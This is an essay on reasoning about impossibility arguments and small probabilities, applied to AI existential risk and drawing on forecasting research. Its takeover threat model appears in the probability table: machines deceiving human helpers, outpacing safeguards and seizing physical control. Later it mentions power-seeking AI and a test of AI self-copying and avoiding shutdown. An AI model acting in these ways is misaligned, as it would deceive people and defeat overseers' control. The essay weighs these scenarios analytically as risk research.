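The Los Alamos physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere were right to trust their answer, but the laboratory later got an important calculation wrong. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo test in March 1954 to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but they had left out reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

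*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this case to show that a calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The same reasoning also shows how much an argument that something is impossible should lower the probability a person assigns to it.

### How much an impossibility argument counts

Let *q* be the chance that the argument is sound and fits the case, and let *p* be the chance that the claim is true if the argument fails. If the argument is sound, the claim is false. If it fails, which has a chance of 1 − *q*, the claim still has a chance *p* of being true. The credence should therefore be

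*p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose *p* is 0.5. Someone who puts 10 percent trust in the argument should end up at 0.45, and someone who puts 99 percent trust in it should end up at 0.005.

Ord and colleagues divide trust in an argument into trust in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculations. The distinction matters for the supposed proof that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data. Its unproved conjecture might have a 98 percent chance of being true, its mathematics a 99 percent chance of being correct, and its assumptions a generous 5 percent chance of fitting human behavior. Multiplying these gives a *q* of about 0.05, which lowers a credence of 0.5 to about 0.48.

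An argument from a single finding in psychology starts with a lower *q* than an argument from physics. Deming cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, in which only 47 percent of the original effects fell within the margin of error of the new results.

The value of *p* also depends on the claim. If the conservation of energy had an exception, a particular inventor's sealed wheel would still almost certainly not work, so *p* for the wheel is tiny. For a machine that outthinks people, *p* is higher, because if the argument against it failed, we would still have the evidence that machines already outthink people at some tasks.

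Several weak impossibility arguments can together lower a credence considerably. Five independent arguments that each deserve 10 percent trust would lower a credence of 0.5 to about 0.30. But the arguments against superhuman AI are not all independent. Chollet's use of the no-free-lunch theorem and the proof about learning from data make much the same mistake, so the second adds little to the first.

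The same reasoning makes extremely small probabilities suspect. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the real risk is about one in a million. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety analysis for an American particle collider. The analysis put one kind of risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 percent. Two researchers did find a gap in the argument, after the collider had been running for five years.

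Very high probabilities have the same problem. One commenter on a forum post about AI risk thought Yudkowsky's model implied a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, but gave the model a 20 percent chance of being right. The commenter put the risk at about 50 percent if the model was wrong, and arrived at 60 percent overall.

### Failed predictions of impossibility

People who distrust impossibility arguments often point to famous scientists who got them wrong. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who doubted powered flight, argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight. His geometry was correct, but his model left out speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine only has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to support its weight.

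In a 1933 speech, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". He was right about the method used at the time, in which scientists fired particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Soon afterward Leo Szilard, who had read a newspaper report of the speech, thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, and the first reactor ran in 1942.

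Like Clarke's other examples, these cases show that eminent scientists can be wrong, but not how often. If scientists dismissed a thousand ideas and were wrong about ten, someone could fill a page with their mistakes even though they had been right 99 percent of the time. Collections of failed predictions leave out the correct dismissals. In 1775, for example, the French Academy stopped considering perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, trisect the angle and double the cube. Mathematicians later proved that the last three are impossible with a ruler and compass.

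A fairer test is to collect predictions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent.

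But the forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The experts' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024 was 60 times too high. Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue", were more accurate than most individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. This record supports giving more weight to fast AI progress, but not to surprising predictions in general.

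### Claims with no mechanism or no precedent

A claim that doesn't conflict with established science needs a different starting point. One is a *base rate*, which is how often similar things have happened. For example, AI Impacts found about one large jump per thousand years of data in the technologies it studied.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the probability of something that has never happened. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If each of the roughly 70 years of AI research counts as a trial without a takeover, the chance of one in the next year is about 1.4 percent. But the rule assumes that the trials are alike, and in most of those years no machine was capable of a takeover. Those years therefore provide little evidence about new conditions, just as living in a warm climate gave Hume's prince little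 evidence about frost.

The answer also depends on the comparison class. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a forum post that tries to make skeptics' gut feeling precise, starts from 12,000 years in which the total value of what people consume has tended to rise. An AI catastrophe would break that trend. Commenters proposed other classes, such as species, nearly all of which have died out, and civilizations, which tend to collapse. One commenter called this "reference class tennis". Another noticed that the curve in the post gives meaningless values from 2047 onward, so it can't be evidence that growth will continue as usual after that date.

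There is no rule for choosing the right reference class, but some classes share more of the relevant causes with the case than others. The 12,000-year rise in consumption is good evidence that societies recover from wars and plagues. It is weaker evidence about how people would fare against more capable competitors, because they faced none in that time. The extinction of other species is also imperfect evidence, because those species did not design the animals that replaced them. It is sensible to try several classes and treat the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty.

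For a claim with no known mechanism, it helps to estimate separately whether a mechanism exists and whether anyone will find it in time. Someone might give dry, self-copying nanofactories a 50 percent chance of being workable and, if they are, a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050, for a combined probability of 10 percent. Both figures are guesses, but separating them shows which one a new experiment should change. For a claim with no precedent, the parts already work, so the main uncertainty is whether they will work together.

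### Is absurdity evidence?

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky argues that the feeling of absurdity misleads people in three situations. They may know a law that should override it, as when a physicist calculates that a helium balloon will rise. They may ignore other abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, because the result sounds silly. Or they may be predicting something whose surface features change too much, as he thinks the world's do over fifty years. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for the "absurd" statement that radio would soon carry a human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved two years later.

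Yudkowsky concludes that crying "absurd" has done worse than saying "I don't know". Whether he is right depends on how small a probability "absurd" stands for. Suppose someone calls ten predictions absurd and one comes true. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the totals are:

| Probability given to each "absurd" prediction | Total score (closer to zero is better) |
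|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | −6.9 |
| 10% | −3.3 |
| 1% | −4.7 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 |

Even when a tenth of the things that seem absurd happen, a person who uses "absurd" to mean a 1 percent chance predicts better than one who gives everything 50 percent. A person who uses it to mean one in ten thousand does worse. A feeling of absurdity is therefore some evidence against a claim, but not enough to justify extreme confidence. Astral Codex Ten recommends writing down predictions to test one's own judgment. If a third of the things someone gives a 1 percent chance come true, that person is dismissing ideas too early.

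The forum post's best point in defense of the feeling is that clever arguments often fail in ways nobody foresaw. It also argues that an idea's appearance in science fiction counts against it, because we hear about bad ideas only when they make a good story. Suppose there are 100 ideas, of which 10 are good, and half of each kind appear in science fiction. If we hear about every good idea and every idea in science fiction, we hear of 5 good and 45 bad ideas from fiction and 5 good ones from elsewhere. An idea from fiction is therefore less likely to be good than the others we hear about. But it is still good 10 percent of the time, the same as an idea picked at random from the 100, so appearing in fiction doesn't make it any less likely to be true.

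The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can also be expressed as a probability calculation. Deming traces a version of it to Laplace, whose example is an urn with one black ball among a million. Suppose a witness who is right 99 percent of the time reports drawing the black ball. The chance that the ball is black is about one in ten thousand, because white balls mistaken for black are far more common than correct reports of the black one. Deming objects that in science we rarely know what is in the urn. A claim that sounds strange doesn't automatically start at one in a million, so someone who demands extraordinary evidence for it first has to justify such a low starting probability.

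MIRI points out that a claim's strangeness matters much less once we have heard the arguments for it. Similarly, shabby paint on a used car is a warning about the engine, but it tells a buyer almost nothing more after a mechanic has taken the engine apart. This holds only as far as we can check the arguments, and nobody can fully check a prediction about machines that don't exist yet. The estimate of how likely the argument is to be wrong should therefore include how often clever arguments fail. Lowering the credence again because the conclusion sounds like a film would count the same doubt twice.

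### Multiplying the claims

The catastrophe argument depends on several claims all being true. To find the probability of that, we multiply the probability of the first claim by the probability of the second *if the first is true*, and so on. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary people. It has a sixth row because the argument also requires the machines' goals to be bad.

| By 2100, if all the rows above are true | Doubter | Worrier |
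|---|---|---|
| Machines beat the best human teams at most work that matters for power | 90% | 90% |
| Some pursue goals for years, even around human obstacles | 50% | 90% |
| Their abilities grow faster than safeguards | 30% | 80% |
| They can persuade or deceive enough helpers | 70% | 95% |
| They could take lasting physical control | 10% | 70% |
| *All five claims* | *0.9%* | *43%* |
| At least one has disastrous goals and acts on them successfully | 10% | 50% |
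| *Catastrophe by this route* | *0.09%* | *22%* |

The two people agree on the first claim and differ by at most a factor of seven on any other row, yet their totals differ by a factor of more than 200. They can disagree this much even if neither thinks any of the claims conflicts with science.

If the worrier came to think an impossibility argument against any one row of the table had a 10 percent chance of being correct, and every route to catastrophe depended on that row, the total would fall by a tenth, from about 22 to 19 percent.

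In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and estimated about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to 40 percent. He again got about 5 percent when he regrouped the argument into three premises, but he didn't consider this a strong check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

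### Linked claims and alternative routes

Splitting an argument into stages can make almost anything look improbable. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50 percent chance and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance of the nomination. That would mean something like an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention. People who are wary of overconfidence hesitate to give any stage as much as 90 percent.

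*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky says the more basic mistake is failing to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be "easy", in which case each of the five claims has a 90 percent chance of being true, or "hard", in which case each has a 10 percent chance. Each claim then has a 50 percent chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances gives 3 percent. But if the first claim is true, AI development is probably easy, so the chance of the second rises to 82 percent. The chances of the other three, each assuming the earlier claims are true, are about 89, 90 and 90 percent. The correct product is nearly 30 percent.

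Links between claims can also lower the total probability. If machines began to evade control, frightened governments might impose much stronger safeguards, which would make the later steps harder.

The total probability also rises if several routes lead to the same result. Suppose AI could gain physical control because people hand it over (20 percent), through robot factories (10 percent), or through nanotechnology (5 percent). If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68 percent, so the chance that at least one works is 32 percent. Removing nanotechnology lowers this only to 28 percent. But if the same obstacle, such as a reliable off switch, would block every route, the total is closer to 20 percent, the figure for the most likely route alone. Listing many routes and slightly overestimating the probability of each can also inflate the total.

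### Where skeptics and worriers really differ

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes another team's 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. By the credence formula, an answer of exactly zero is justified only if the researcher completely trusts an impossibility argument. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 percent. This adds little evidence, because the models probably repeat what people have written.

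The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined why people disagree, which a survey doesn't show. Eleven skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks in 2023 reading and debating. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

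The first claim doesn't explain it either. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields of mental work, and the worried group gave 88 percent. They disagreed about forecasts and mechanisms, not laws of nature: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

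The two groups had also chosen different comparison classes. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The skeptics also put less trust in arguments with many steps. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast used slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises to 5.47. If every premise had a 90 percent chance of being true and the argument needed all of them, that difference would lower the argument's chance of holding only from about 56 to 54 percent.

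The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being. The skeptics gave 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent. The skeptics did not dismiss small risks, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Evidence that both groups would accept is scarce. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Forecasting records have not settled the matter yet, because accuracy on the first 38 questions of the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk.

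In newer forecasts, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and 10 percent if it was rapid. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters now expect AI to reach 80 percent success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts do. In 2022 superforecasters were more doubtful than experts about AI progress. If the skeptics of 2023 have changed their minds in the same way, more of the remaining disagreement is about machines' goals, the difficulty of physical control and how well people will respond.
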